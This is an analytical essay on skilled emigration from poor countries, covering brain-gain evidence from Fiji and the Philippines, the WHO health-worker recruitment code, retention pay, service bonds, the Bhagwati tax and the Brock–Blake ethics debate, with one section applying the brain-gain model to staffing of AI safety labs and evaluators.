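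In *Human Capital Investment under Exit Options*, Chand and Clemens (2019) studied emigration from Fiji after the 1987 coup. The army had overthrown a government with wide support among Fijians of Indian descent (Indo-Fijians). The new rulers reserved half of public-service posts for indigenous Fijians and cut university funding for Indo-Fijians. Skilled Indo-Fijians left in large numbers, mostly for Australia, New Zealand and Canada.

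Chand and Clemens used the indigenous population for comparison. Emigration alone would have reduced the share of skilled workers by 3.08 percentage points, a large loss given that only 4.32% of the workforce had been skilled before the coup. But new training added 3.42 points, so the share rose slightly.

The increase in education among Indo-Fijians was concentrated in the kinds that helped people get visas, although discrimination might have pushed them towards education even if they could not have left. Australia gave applicants points for university-level qualifications and for certain occupations. University enrolment rose sharply, while the gap at secondary school did not widen at first. At the main university, the number of Indo-Fijian graduates grew fastest in subjects that earned points, such as computing and accounting.

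Many of the people who left were experienced workers, while their replacements had just finished their studies. A count of qualifications doesn't capture this difference, but it would matter to a hospital or a testing institute.

### When the gain fails to appear

For the pool to grow, training places have to expand. In the Philippines, private colleges that already taught other subjects added nursing programmes. In provinces where few colleges could do this, enrolment hardly rose. Docquier writes that there was no brain gain among African doctors because medical schools had too little room for the students whom jobs abroad might have attracted to medicine.

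Quality may also fall. Among the extra nursing graduates who sat the Philippine licensing exam, 38.4% passed, compared with 58% before the visa boom. The new courses may have been worse, the new students may have been weaker, or people who had failed years earlier may have tried again. The figure of nine nurses per emigrant excludes everyone who failed, but passing the exam doesn't show that the new nurses were as good as the ones who left.

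Chand and Clemens looked for signs that the most able families had left Fiji. Indo-Fijian children did better on a national school exam in 2006 than in 1986, both in absolute terms and relative to indigenous children. This evidence is indirect, since schools may have improved, but it does not support the fear that emigration had drained the country of ability.

Countries with very high exit rates need the largest increase in training to keep as many skilled people as they would if no one left. If 80% leave, the share who train must rise fivefold. Docquier estimates that about half of developing countries with fewer than a million working-age adults are in a vicious circle, in which a weak economy drives skilled people out and their departure keeps it weak. Small countries can avoid a loss of graduates, as Fiji did, but Fiji had universities, and other countries' visa rules rewarded degrees.

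Even where emigration eventually enlarges the skilled workforce, the losses come before the gains. Emigrants leave as soon as they get visas, but training new workers takes years. A nursing degree in the Philippines, for example, takes four. When workers from the European Union's new eastern members gained access to jobs further west, labour costs at companies in the countries they left rose by 7% and productivity fell by 6%, according to research that Batista and colleagues review. These effects faded as the companies adjusted.

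Batista and colleagues conclude that chances to emigrate often increase the number of skilled people at home. But much of their evidence comes from a few large middle-income countries, such as India, the Philippines and Mexico, and they warn that poorer and more fragile countries may fare worse. They also point out that gaining nurses or programmers doesn't necessarily help a country that needed doctors or civil engineers more.

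### Workers who return

Emigrants can also help the country they left by coming back with new skills. Khanna and Morales estimate that between 15% and 24% of Indian computer workers in the United States returned within six years. NBER's *The Rise of High-Skilled Migration from Asia to the US* attributes their return to visa limits and the long wait for permanent residence.

Scientists who return home make their colleagues more productive. In one study that Batista et al. cite, after an African scientist with American training came home, colleagues who had never left published 12% more. Another study found that foreign scholars on Fulbright fellowships, which require them to go home after their stay in the United States, had far more influence on research in their home countries than similar scientists without that obligation.

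Docquier is more cautious about large waves of return and sees them mainly as a result of economic development. On that view, a country has to offer good jobs before its emigrants will come back.

### Money that emigrants send home

Remittances, the money migrants send to relatives, can pay for schooling that a family could not otherwise afford. Researchers tested this in the Philippines using sudden changes in exchange rates, which made some migrants' foreign wages worth much more at home than others'. Provinces whose migrants benefited most from these changes became richer, and later migrants from those provinces were better educated.

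In Fiji, Indo-Fijian households spent much more on university education than indigenous households did, and the difference remained when Chand and Clemens adjusted for the cash gifts each family received. The prospect of leaving can therefore lead people to get more training even if emigrants send nothing back. Remittances do little for a public service unless the government taxes them or families spend them on it.

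### Networks of people abroad

Emigrants who never return may still pass on ideas and contacts. Batista and colleagues cite a study of Europe in which each 1% rise in emigration led to 0.64% more patent applications in the country of origin over the next two years. Indian, Chinese, Israeli and Taiwanese engineers in the United States helped start computer industries in their home countries by providing money, advice and introductions. Docquier and Rapoport likewise conclude in a survey of the research that skilled emigration can create useful networks.

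The benefits depend on who leaves. Former top students from Ghana and several Pacific countries rarely helped companies in their home countries make deals or get started, wherever they lived. When researchers with foreign contacts moved west from the EU's new member states, the countries they left collaborated less across borders because those contacts had moved with them.

### How AI safety compares

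Nobody appears to have tested the brain-gain model on AI safety, so applying it there means extrapolating from studies of nurses and programmers. Evaluators correspond to the source country and labs to the destination. The model also has to account for people who leave the field. A nurse who doesn't get a visa usually stays in the Philippines, but a safety researcher who doesn't get a lab job may leave the field instead of joining an evaluator.

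Let T again be the number of people who finish safety training each year, p the share who go to labs, and j the share of the rest who join evaluators. Evaluators then recruit T(1 − p)j people a year.

| What happens (imaginary numbers) | Finish training | Join labs | Share of the rest who join evaluators | Evaluators' recruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs hire nobody | 200 | 0 | 15% | 30 |
| Labs take half, but training doubles | 400 | 200 | 15% | 30 |
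| Labs take half, and training triples | 600 | 300 | 15% | 45 |
| Training triples, but fewer of the rest want evaluation jobs | 600 | 300 | 8% | 24 |
| Labs take half, and training cannot expand | 200 | 100 | 15% | 15 |

Evaluators gain recruits only in the third row, where the number of trainees triples and the share of the remaining trainees willing to work for evaluators stays the same.

Lab jobs probably attract some people into AI safety. High pay is the obvious reason, and even a chance of getting such a job can appeal to a trainee. The number of safety papers has risen sharply as the labs have grown, but public alarm about AI, new funding and more capable models could each explain part of that rise, and nobody has separated their effects.

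Many recruits may also have switched from other AI research, much as Filipino students switched to nursing. Evaluators would still gain, because people who would otherwise have made models more capable would have learned skills that evaluators can use. Researchers could use Khanna and Morales's method to test whether lab jobs draw students into safety work. They could compare university departments that have many former students on labs' safety teams with departments that have few, and check whether interest in safety courses diverges when the labs expand or freeze hiring.

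The number of training places seems to be the main limit on how many people can be trained. MATS already turns away most of its applicants. If lab salaries attracted another 1,000 applicants, it could choose better fellows but would not train more of them unless it added places. So lab jobs might first raise the quality of trainees, the opposite of what happened to nurses in the Philippines.

More training places require more mentors, and many mentors work at labs that could move them to more urgent work at any time. The Philippine experience suggests that growth would be less easily disrupted if universities that already teach machine learning added courses in testing whether models are dangerous. The universities would still need experienced people to teach those courses.

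Junior training can grow quickly because a fellowship lasts about three months, compared with four years for a nursing degree. But it doesn't replace senior evaluators, and a headcount would hide their loss, as Fiji's count of qualifications did.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people who miss out on lab jobs become evaluators, because MATS's published figures don't separate evaluation organizations from other employers. Trainees who want a lab job have reason to study what labs hire for. This helps evaluation organizations if labs are hiring for red teaming, but much less if they are hiring for interpretability.

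Evaluators also need money to hire the researchers who stay. A surplus of safety researchers would do little for the US testing centre, which could afford to hire few of them. A brain gain is more likely to help AISI or METR, which have more money for hiring good applicants.

The labs' share of safety staff gives a rough idea of how many more people must be trained to keep the same number outside the labs. Earlier estimates put that share between 8% and 42%. If a quarter of trained people go to labs, training has to grow by a third to leave as many outside. If 42% go, it has to grow by 72%. The field has been growing by about a fifth a year, which could make up either loss within a few years, but only if much of that growth is due to lab jobs and wouldn't have happened anyway.

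**Do people and resources flow back?** Some lab staff have moved to evaluators, bringing recent knowledge of unreleased models. Expiring visas sent many Indian programmers home, but nothing forces lab staff to move to evaluators. Whether they do depends on evaluators offering work they want, which fits Docquier's view that good jobs come before people return in large numbers.

The papers and open software that labs release are more like the knowledge emigrants pass on than the money they send home. An evaluator in Nairobi can use a Google DeepMind paper for free and without reducing anyone else's use of it. But labs publish least about their newest models, and evaluators' knowledge of those models is the most out of date. Two of the most useful shared tools, Inspect and Hawk, came from AISI and METR, not labs.

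Donations are the closest match to remittances. Some current and former employees of AI companies have helped to fund AVERI, and labs have given METR free computing and access to models. Unlike a Filipino nurse who sends money to her parents, a lab that gives an evaluator free computing can gain influence over an inspection of its own work, because it can withdraw the computing if it dislikes the results.

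## Ethical recruitment codes in medicine and their results

Training can replace the people who leave, but it takes years and in some countries never catches up with departures. Governments have therefore also tried to restrain the employers who recruit them. A recruitment code is a set of rules, usually voluntary, on when and how an employer may recruit from places that are short of staff. Health services have had such codes for over 25 years. The codes have improved the data on migration and prompted some national laws, but there is little sign that voluntary rules alone have cut the number of health workers who leave.

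### The British and Commonwealth codes

In 1999, Britain's Department of Health issued guidance on recruiting foreign nurses. In 2001, it published a code that also covered doctors and other health professionals. In the code, the department told National Health Service (NHS) employers not to recruit actively in developing countries with staff shortages unless the two governments had agreed to it.

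The early code had large gaps, according to *Effect of UK policy on medical migration* (Blacklock, Heneghan and colleagues, 2012). The department first gave employers a list of the countries concerned in 2003, naming 151. Hospitals could still recruit junior doctors for training posts and hire anyone who applied without being approached. The code did not cover private hospitals and recruitment agencies until December 2004. Compliance was voluntary, and nobody monitored it nationally.

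Recruitment agencies now risk losing business if they break the rules. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* (Tam, Edge and Hoffman, 2016) describes how an investigation can end with an agency's removal from the approved list, after which it can no longer supply staff to the NHS, the country's largest employer. NHS Employers, which runs the list, wants private as well as public employers to use it. The current code also covers social care.

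The Commonwealth, whose members include Britain and many of the countries Britain recruited from, adopted its own code in May 2003. Edge and Hoffman (2013) list the code's main features in *Empirical impact evaluation of the WHO Global Code of Practice*. Governments were to consider how recruitment would affect the source country, then sign agreements with each other and find ways to detect breaches. The Commonwealth also proposed the code as a model for the world.

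### The WHO code of 2010

The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's member states, adopted a global code on the international recruitment of health workers in May 2010, after six years of negotiation. The code is voluntary, and many of its provisions apply only "to the extent possible" (WHO, 2010).

The best-known provision of the WHO Global Code of Practice on the International Recruitment of Health Personnel is Article 5.1, under which governments "should discourage active recruitment" from developing countries with critical shortages of health workers. The code doesn't define active recruitment or require governments to forbid it. Under Article 4.2, employers should also not seek to recruit people who still owe service to their own country's health system under a fair contract.

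Under Article 3.4, the code does not limit health workers' freedom to move lawfully to a country that wants to admit and employ them. A hospital can therefore hire a nurse from a country with a severe shortage and comply fully with the code, provided that she contacted the hospital first.

Articles 4.4 to 4.6 cover the fair treatment of migrants. Migrants should get accurate information about a job before they accept it. Employers should hire, promote and pay them by the same criteria as locally trained staff, and give them the same legal rights and chances of further training. These rules don't protect the patients whom migrants leave behind, and may even increase emigration, since a job abroad is more attractive if the employer has to treat foreigners well.

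The health systems of both source and destination countries should benefit from migration, and Article 5.2 of the code suggests how agreements between governments could achieve this. A destination country might pay for training, help the source country keep its staff, pair hospitals in the two countries or support workers who want to return. The code sets no minimum contribution, so a government that recruits a thousand nurses and offers a few training courses in return can argue that it has complied.

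Articles 3.6 and 5.4 address demand by stating that countries should train and keep enough health workers to meet their own needs as far as possible. This could help source countries more than any rule about recruiters, because a hospital with no vacancies has no reason to hire from abroad. However, it takes years of spending on medical schools and nursing courses, and foreign recruitment is cheaper.

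Finally, Article 7.2 provides for governments to send the WHO data on migration and recruitment laws every three years.

### The safeguards list

The WHO began publishing a "support and safeguards list" of the countries with the most pressing health worker shortages. The first list had 47 countries (WHO, 2020). The second had 55 (WHO, 2023), of which 37 were in Africa, according to Down To Earth's *37 of 55 countries facing health worker shortages in Africa*.

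To get on the 2023 list, a country had to have fewer doctors, nurses and midwives than the global median of 49 per 10,000 people. It also had to score below 55 on an index of access to essential health services, according to HEJNU, a network of Ugandan health journalists.

Neither condition measures emigration, so a country that trains few nurses can be on the list even if hardly any leave. A country can also lose many specialists and stay off the list because its basic services are good enough. Some countries outside the list have complained to the WHO that foreign recruiters are damaging particular services, which can happen in a small island state when a few people leave.

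The Center for Global Development's *Amendments to the Code Regulating Health Worker Mobility Were Adopted* explains that destination countries can still recruit from a listed country under an agreement between governments that includes help for the source country's health system. But many are wary of recruiting from listed countries at all.

### Active recruitment and unprompted applications

A British hospital that sends staff to Accra to interview nurses is recruiting actively. If one of those nurses instead finds the vacancy online and applies from home, the hospital has not violated most codes, although Ghana loses a nurse either way. An AI lab that advertised on its website and waited for testers to apply would not violate them either, if the same rules covered AI labs.

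An expert group reviewing the code considered the term "active recruitment" almost outdated, according to its interim findings in WHO's *Health and care workforce* (2025). People can learn of jobs through social media without an agent, and a government can attract thousands of people by simplifying visas or the recognition of foreign qualifications. The group found that such policies had become more common than targeted recruitment. Of 73 countries that described how foreign health workers arrived, 84% mentioned direct applications for jobs or courses, and 42% mentioned agencies or employers.

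This limits what even a well-enforced code can do. Let a be the share of arrivals who come through active recruitment, c the share of that recruitment the code stops, and d the share of those people who then apply by themselves. Arrivals fall by:

a × c × (1 − d)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 nurses a year arrive from listed countries, 400 of them through recruiters. A code that stops half of this recruitment affects 200 nurses. If half of those nurses apply on their own and still come, arrivals fall by 10%, to 900. If every recruiter complied, arrivals would still fall by only 20%.

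### What the World Health Assembly decided in 2025 and 2026

At the assembly in May 2025, several countries asked for clauses to make the code enforceable, according to Health Policy Watch's *Countries Call for Enforcement of Code on International Recruitment of Health Workers*. Delegates agreed only to discuss the expert group's proposals in regional meetings and return to them a year later.

In May 2026 the assembly amended the code for the first time in 16 years. WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly daily update* (2026) lists three main changes. The code now covers health workers who take jobs as care workers abroad, such as a nurse who goes to work in a British care home. It also applies during emergencies, and it encourages destination countries to invest in the health systems that supply their staff. WHO published the new edition in November 2026.

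The code remains voluntary, and the changes disappointed some of the people they were meant to help. The World Health Professions Alliance, speaking for 47 million health professionals, supported the proposals but doubted they would be enough to stem the growth of active recruitment (*WHPA statement, led by FIP*, 2026). Public Services International, a federation of trade unions, wanted governments to apply the safeguards list more strictly and to regulate recruitment companies.

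The assembly also decided that the WHO should update the list every three years and apply it more flexibly. The expert group had suggested letting a listed country tell the WHO that it accepts foreign recruitment, for instance because it has more nurses than jobs. The WHO has since sent governments a provisional 2026 list and asked whether they want to use this option.

### What people in the field noticed

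Edge and Hoffman surveyed people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States in early 2011, less than a year after the WHO adopted the code. They emailed 334 people who worked on health recruitment or its regulation, and 42 replied. Sixty percent of respondents thought their colleagues had not heard of the code, 93% had seen no specific change in their work because of it, and 86% said it had had no meaningful effect on recruitment in their country.

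The survey came very early, and about a fifth of respondents said it might be too soon to tell. Only four of the 42 worked in government, to which most of the code applies. People who had never heard of the code may have been less likely to answer, in which case awareness was even lower than it appeared.

Tam, Edge and Hoffman repeated the survey in 2014. Of 393 people, 44 replied, and the researchers concluded that the main findings had not changed. Almost half the respondents (21) knew of no changes their country expected to make because of the code, and only four knew of any.

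But the second survey was less negative than the first about whether the code had had a meaningful effect, with only 15 of the 44 respondents disagreeing that it had. The other 29 did not necessarily think it had worked, since many people said they knew too little to answer every question. The two surveys are good evidence that the code was not widely known among people who should have known it, but they drew too few replies to show reliably how many health workers it stopped from leaving.

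More recent reports to the WHO from recruitment agencies were more positive. Of 38 agencies that reported on their work in 2023, 84% knew of the code and 89% said they were committed to following it. However, agencies that ignore the code have little reason to report, and any agency can easily claim to be committed when nobody checks.

### What British registrations show

Blacklock and colleagues used a more direct measure, the number of foreign-trained doctors who newly registered to practise in Britain each year from 2000 to 2010. They compared the trend with the dates of policy changes. If the code worked, registrations from poor countries should have fallen after it began to cover doctors in 2001.

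Registrations of doctors trained in Africa and south Asia more than doubled, from 3,105 in 2001 to 7,343 in 2003. The government had promised in 2000 to add 7,500 consultants and 2,000 family doctors to the NHS in England, and British medical schools could not supply them in time. It also hired a private consultancy to coordinate an international recruitment drive. Employers were therefore under pressure to recruit abroad to meet their targets, even though a voluntary code advised caution about where they recruited.

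Registrations fell later, after other changes.

| Doctors trained in | New registrations at the peak | New registrations afterwards | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 3,206 (2003) | 4 (2004) | Britain and South Africa signed an agreement in May 2003 |
| India and Pakistan | 4,626 (2004) | 1,169 (2007) | Doctors came off the list of shortage occupations, and foreign trainees began to need work permits |

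The fall from 3,206 to 4 may overstate the agreement's effect. Some South Africans may have registered early because they knew the agreement was coming, which would have inflated the figure for 2003 and reduced the next one. Britain also amended the Medical Act, its law on doctors' registration, at about the same time. Finally, doctors could register without ever working in Britain, so the figures don't show how many moved there.

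The code had no visible benefit for the rest of Africa, where no similar agreement applied. African countries other than South Africa accounted for 522 new registrations in 2003. The figure for the whole continent was 722 in 2010, although registrations from South Africa had stayed very low. Some doctors came instead from the EU's new member states, with 749 registrations from Romania and Bulgaria alone in 2010.

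These figures can't show what would have happened without the code. Registrations might have risen even faster after 2001, and Blacklock and colleagues had no similar country without a code for comparison. Some of the Indian doctors may also have come to Britain within the rules, because Britain had agreements that allowed active recruitment from parts of India.

Tam and colleagues are more positive about the British code. They point out that the foreign-trained share of new doctors fell from 74.7% in 2003 to 45.2% in 2007, but accept that the code may not have been the main cause. The figures come from a 2009 evaluation by Buchan, McPake and colleagues, *Does a code make a difference*, which found that nurse arrivals had peaked in 2002 and doctor arrivals in 2004. Weaker British demand for staff contributed to the decline.

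Immigration rules and registration requirements, which for many doctors include exams, also affect who comes. *Drivers and barriers of international migration of doctors*, a review of research on Britain, highlights both as barriers. Researchers would need to know when each changed, and for which countries, before attributing a fall in arrivals to a recruitment code.

The same problem affects the most encouraging result for the WHO code, the fall of nearly 30% in yearly emigration of doctors from shortage countries after 2010. In November 2010, six months after the WHO adopted the code, Britain capped visas for skilled workers with job offers. It also stopped admitting doctors who had no offer. The cap can't explain a fall across many destinations, but a change in visa rules could easily be mistaken for an effect of the code. In the United States, the number of doctors trained in sub-Saharan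 Africa was still growing by 5.4% a year in 2013, according to Tam and colleagues.

Doctors and nurses still leave the listed countries in large numbers, according to more recent figures. The WHO counted about 72,000 doctors and 164,000 nurses who had trained in one of the 55 countries and were working in 79 destination countries, or 11% of all doctors and nurses from the listed countries. The expert group cited Britain's nursing register as evidence that substantial numbers still arrive through direct applications.

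The WHO's experts distinguish the code's effect on laws from its effect on behaviour, and the effect on laws has been greater. By 2024, 36 countries reported laws or policies in line with the code. Germany, for example, has a law against active recruitment from listed countries. But the experts concluded that migration keeps growing even where governments follow the code, because the pay, working conditions and shortages that cause it have not changed.

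### Agreements between governments

An agreement between two countries can be much more specific than a global code. In 2006 China, which was training more health workers than it could employ, agreed with Britain that British employers would recruit only through regulated agencies and not from rural areas. In 2008 Canada agreed with the Philippines to support the training and development of health workers there in return for recruiting nurses. Tam and colleagues think such agreements work better than the WHO code because each government gets something it wants, but they give no figures for how many workers moved under either agreement or what the source country gained.

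Britain has since signed agreements with Kenya (2021) and Nepal (2022) to recruit nurses through official channels. Kenya was not on the WHO's 2023 list, so that agreement goes further than the code requires. Germany's Triple Win programme, which began in 2013, helps nurses from countries such as the Philippines learn German and find jobs. Its name refers to the expected benefits for the nurses, their home countries and Germany.

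The third benefit is the hardest to demonstrate. A programme can easily report how many nurses it placed, but the source country gains only if its patients do no worse, or if it receives enough money and training to make up for their loss. If the programme selects experienced intensive-care nurses, a hospital may struggle to replace them even in a country with thousands of unemployed graduates.

Few governments publish the figures needed to settle this. In the latest reporting round, countries listed 94 agreements on health workers but gave the number of workers for only 33. Work for the WHO's 2024 guidance on such agreements found that source countries' health systems had not benefited in proportion to what destination countries received. According to the Center for Global Development, many agreements contain only vague promises of investment and no way to track whether it arrives.

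A source country is in a weak position to demand more, because destination countries can mostly get the staff they need through direct applications and lose little if talks fail. Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* quotes the final report of the WHO's experts, which concluded that rich countries save a great deal on training while the hoped-for investments in poorer countries' health systems "have not materialised". Jamaica is now negotiating for staff with the Philippines, India, Ghana and Nigeria, so a country that loses nurses to richer countries may replace them with nurses from poorer ones.

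### Whether the codes are worth having

Critics argue that codes can hurt health workers without helping any patients. The Center for Global Development gives the example of Ghana, where trained nurses are underemployed but "blocked" from jobs abroad because destination countries misread the WHO code as a ban. These nurses lose much higher salaries, and patients in Ghana receive no additional care. Evidence that keeping doctors in a country doesn't move them to rural clinics strengthens this argument.

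The objection is to recruiters avoiding whole countries, since the code itself protects the right to leave and allows agreements. It also applies less to a country that can pay for nurses but can't fill its posts. Some listed countries told the WHO that foreign recruitment was not a problem for them, while others welcomed the protection, and several unlisted countries asked to be added. Letting each government choose, as the 2026 decision does, would help Ghana's unemployed nurses if their government agreed. But a health ministry that wants to keep wages down might prefer to have more nurses than jobs, so it may not choose what nurses would.

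Defenders reply that a voluntary code was never likely to stop migration but has other uses. Taylor and Dhillon, in *The WHO Global Code of Practice on the International Recruitment of Health*, present it as a set of shared ethical standards and a forum where countries can keep negotiating. Edge and Hoffman, despite their poor survey results, note that political pressure can constrain governments even without a legal penalty, and that countries could later write the rules into a treaty. One Australian respondent in the 2014 survey thought rich countries had made serious efforts to comply because they did not want to look like exploiters.

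The growth in reporting is the strongest evidence for the defenders. The number of countries that sent the WHO a report rose from 56 in the first round to 86 in the fifth, and 130 countries supplied data on foreign health workers at least once between 2013 and 2023. Much of what researchers now know about where doctors and nurses go depends on such data. A binding treaty might have produced more reports, since 99% of countries report under the binding International Health Regulations, but governments might have refused to sign one.

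Reporting can put pressure on recruiters only if it reaches them, and a Canadian respondent to the 2014 survey complained that the people who write the reports are not the ones who recruit. Nine respondents wanted regular public reporting of how well each country complied. Only 16 of the 55 listed countries, where the harm is likely to be greatest, had reported by September 2024, so the WHO knows much less about the hospitals that lost nurses than about those that gained them.

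## Pay, compulsory service and taxes, and who should bear the cost

Recruitment codes rely on restraint by employers abroad. A government that is losing doctors and nurses can also raise their pay, require a period of service in return for training, or seek money from the people who leave or the countries that hire them.

### Higher pay at home

The best evidence on pay comes from Ghana, where the government suddenly restructured health workers' pay scale. *Wages And Health Worker Retention* (Antwi and Phillips, 2013) used the changes to estimate how pay affects departures. Among workers aged 20 to 35 in professions that tend to migrate, about 8% left the public payroll each year. A 10% pay rise cut that rate by one percentage point and raised a worker's chance of still being on the payroll after ten years from 43% to 49%. It had no detectable effect on older workers or on professions that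 seldom emigrate. Some of those who left may have joined private clinics in Ghana, but departures from the payroll rose and fell with emigration, so Antwi and Phillips conclude that higher pay worked mainly by keeping people in the country.

A 10% pay rise that cuts the share of staff leaving each year from 8% to 7% is expensive at first. For every 100 workers, it costs ten old salaries a year and keeps one extra person in the first year. The cost per extra worker falls as the people who stayed accumulate. If a service recruits the same number each year, it ends up with a seventh more staff and a pay bill about 26% higher, so each extra worker costs 1.8 old salaries a year. The cost is higher if older staff, who would have stayed anyway, get the same rise.

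Okeke (2013), in *Do Higher Salaries Lower Physician Migrations?*, studied the same programme by counting Ghanaian doctors in 16 OECD countries, and estimated that after six years there were about 10% fewer than there would have been without it. That count includes doctors who left long before the pay rise, so new departures must have fallen by much more than 10%, unless many doctors came home. But the result changes with the statistical model, and Okeke advises caution. In a more recent survey, *Factors influencing the intention of doctors to emigrate*, 71.8% of Ghanaian doctors still intended to leave, citing working conditions and postgraduate training as well as money.

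Malawi started from much lower pay. From 2004 to 2010, the British aid department and the Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, helped the government raise public health workers' pay by 52%. *An economic perspective on Malawi's medical "brain drain"* gives salaries before and after the rise, which can be compared with British starting salaries for nurses and senior doctors.

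| | Monthly pay before | Monthly pay after | British pay as a multiple, before | British pay as a multiple, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-level nurse | $108 | $190 | 26 | 15 |
| Senior doctor | $243 | $1,600 | 42 | 6 |

Malawi raised health workers' pay to lift them out of poverty and stop them from leaving the profession within Malawi, not to match British pay. Even so, the medical charity MSF reported that emigration had slowed from 86 health workers in 2005. The number of staff in 11 priority professions also grew by 53% by 2009, though higher pay doesn't explain all of that growth because the programme also expanded training. In Zimbabwe, vacancies fell in every health profession after a tax-free salary supplement, according to HEART's *Salary supplementation for health workers*.

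The weakness of donor-funded supplements is that they may end when donors stop paying. *External support for retention allowances* found that Malawi had done little to create a system that could sustain its supplements, although the programme had provided for one.

*Migration of South African health workers*, a survey of 694 workers, found that low pay was not correlated with thoughts of moving, which seems to contradict all this. But comparing badly paid workers with well-paid ones doesn't show how either group would respond to a pay rise, and a well-paid doctor may have more to gain abroad than a badly paid assistant.

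### Service in return for training

A government can fund someone's training in return for a promise to work for some years where staff are short, instead of paying everyone more. *Financial incentives for return of service in underserved areas* (Bärnighausen and Bloom, 2009) reviewed 43 studies of such schemes. Thirty-four were about the United States and only one was about a developing country, South Africa. Some schemes gave students scholarships or loans, while others repaid the debts of people who had already qualified or gave them cash.

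Across 25 schemes, about 71% of the participants who were due to serve had served or were serving. The rest defaulted or paid to leave, with buy-outs ranging from half the original sum without interest to three times the loan plus interest. The rate was higher in schemes with no buy-out (84% against 67%), but the difference was not statistically significant. American state schemes that signed people up after training kept more of them than schemes that signed up students, probably because medical students' plans change. A student who starts out wanting to be a family doctor may later choose surgery.

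In six of seven studies, participants were less likely than other health workers to stay where they first served, and many had little choice about where they went. But in 11 of 13 studies, participants were more likely than others to work in some underserved area. Only 20% of 183 written accounts from members of the National Health Service Corps, the largest American scheme, were positive, whereas 71% to 90% of participants in surveys of state schemes said they would join again.

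That last finding could arise even if the schemes changed nothing. Suppose 30 out of 100 doctors would work in poor areas anyway, and 20 of those 30 accept the money. All 20 participants then work in poor areas, but only 10 of the other 80 do, even though the scheme changed nobody's choice. Bärnighausen and Bloom conclude that no study fully ruled out this kind of selection, so we can't conclude from the evidence that the schemes increased the supply of health workers.

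The comparisons also left out people who took the money and never served. If 100 people sign up, 71 serve and 40 of those stay in poor areas, a study that counts only those who served reports that 56% stayed. If none of the others work in poor areas, the figure for everyone who signed up is 40%. A government could get a better answer by randomly varying the size of the offer between medical schools or graduating years, though Bärnighausen and Bloom doubt this would be politically feasible.

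### A tax on emigrants

In 1972 the economist Jagdish Bhagwati proposed that skilled emigrants from poor countries pay an extra income tax. In Bhagwati and Hamada's *Tax Policy in the Presence of Emigration* (1982), the money goes either to the country the emigrant left or to developing countries jointly. The first version of the tax was 15% of income indefinitely, and a later version was 10% for ten years. The tax was meant to cover the cost of training, the taxes emigrants would have paid at home, and the value of their work to others beyond what they earned. According to Dumitru (2012), in *Skilled Migration*, Bhagwati hoped to reconcile the right to leave with concern for the poor.

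The sums could be large by the source country's standards. A Malawian nurse on the British starting salary of $33,290 would pay $3,329 a year at 10%, enough to employ one and a half mid-level nurses in Malawi at the higher pay rate. Over ten years, the nurse would pay more than three times the $9,330 that Muula, Panulo and Maseko gave as the cost of a Malawian nurse's education.

Governments have not widely adopted the tax, largely because it is hard to collect. A poor country has little power to tax income that people earn abroad, and the host country may refuse to collect tax for another government. Oberman (2013), in *Can Brain Drain Justify Immigration Restrictions?*, notes that the United States taxes its citizens abroad, but that emigrants might change citizenship to avoid such a tax. A corrupt government could also waste the money, and even a well-run one can use it to replace a doctor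 only if there is another doctor to hire.

The tax could also weaken the brain gain by making jobs abroad less attractive. *Brain Drain, Education Subsidy and the Bhagwati Tax* (Schiff, 2026) examines whether the case for the tax is compatible with the brain-gain model. A 10% tax would probably reduce the incentive only slightly. A nursing student with a one-in-five chance of earning four times the home salary can expect, on average, 1.6 times the home salary without the tax and 1.52 times with it.

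### Training that the destination pays for

The economist Michael Clemens proposed raising the money before anyone moves. In a Global Skill Partnership, the destination country or its employers help pay for training in the source country, and some of the graduates then move while others stay. The Center for Global Development's *Global Skill Partnerships* describes this arrangement for nurses moving from Eastern to Western Europe.

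If German hospitals paid to train 100 more nurses in another country and 50 of them moved to Germany, the source country would gain 50 nurses at no cost, without having to stop anyone from leaving. Paying first also avoids a problem with many agreements between governments, in which the destination country gets its nurses but the promised investment may never arrive. But the source country gains nothing if the partnership uses training places and teachers that would have trained nurses anyway, or if no local hospital can afford to employ the 50 who stay.

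The OECD notes that a 2018 draft of the United Nations' Global Compact for Migration called for such partnerships, and the Center for Global Development lists pilots, including one for nurses between the Philippines and Germany. But Sauer and Volarević (2021), in *Transnational Skills and Mobility Partnerships (TSMP)*, found that partnerships were few and small and that researchers had rarely studied their results. The design is promising, but nobody has shown that it works on a large scale.

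### Whether a state may require service

The philosophers Gillian Brock and Michael Blake take opposite sides in their book *Debating Brain Drain* (2015). In *Justice, Fairness, and the Brain Drain*, Blake and Brock (2016) agree that the loss of skilled people from poor countries is morally troubling, but disagree about what those countries may do to prevent it.

Brock's argument runs roughly as follows:

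1. People need effective states to live decent lives, and such states need skilled workers.
2. In some poor countries, emigration causes losses that its benefits don't make up for.
3. A poor but responsible government spends scarce public money on training as an investment for its citizens, so it may expect a return.
4. Students have no prior right to this training, and they can refuse its terms before they start.
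5. A short period of service would help to meet urgent needs without asking too much of anyone.

Such a government may therefore impose a limited duty to serve or pay tax, even though rich countries should do more. Brock (2016), in *Responsibilities In An Unjust World*, suggests a year of work in an underserved community as part of a degree or as a condition of a licence to practise. She compares this to jury duty, which also interrupts people's lives temporarily to protect others' basic interests. The comparison is imperfect because jury duty can fall on almost any citizen and usually lasts much less than a year.

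The second and fifth premises depend on evidence. Brock accepts that the argument applies only where a country suffers a net loss, and Clemens's results for Africa suggest that such losses may be less common than people assume. The studies of service schemes do not establish whether service increases staff numbers in underserved areas. Kolers, in a review of *Debating Brain Drain*, questions whether training doctors is a good use of a poor country's health budget.

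Blake's case against holding people rests on different premises:

1. Everyone has a duty to reduce global injustice, and people born in poor countries don't have a larger share of it.
2. A state may coerce people only for reasons that they could accept, given their own interests. Other people's needs are not enough.
3. A state may govern the people on its territory, but this gives it no right to keep them there.
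4. A tax takes money, which is only a means to people's ends, whereas forced work makes them serve ends that someone else has chosen.
5. Governments would abuse a power to compel work, even if a few uses of it were justified.

On this view a state may not hold someone for even a day, except perhaps in an extreme emergency. A signed contract does not change that. Blake (2016), in *Ethics, Politics, and Emigration*, notes that American law has long been hostile to forcing people to do work they agreed to. He calls the brain drain a moral tragedy, a problem with no solution that is both effective and permissible.

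Brock replies that patients also have human rights, including a right to medical care, and that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights allows limits on freedom to protect others' rights. Blake suggests that poor countries should deal with bad government first, but Kolers objects that people without basic health care can't wait.

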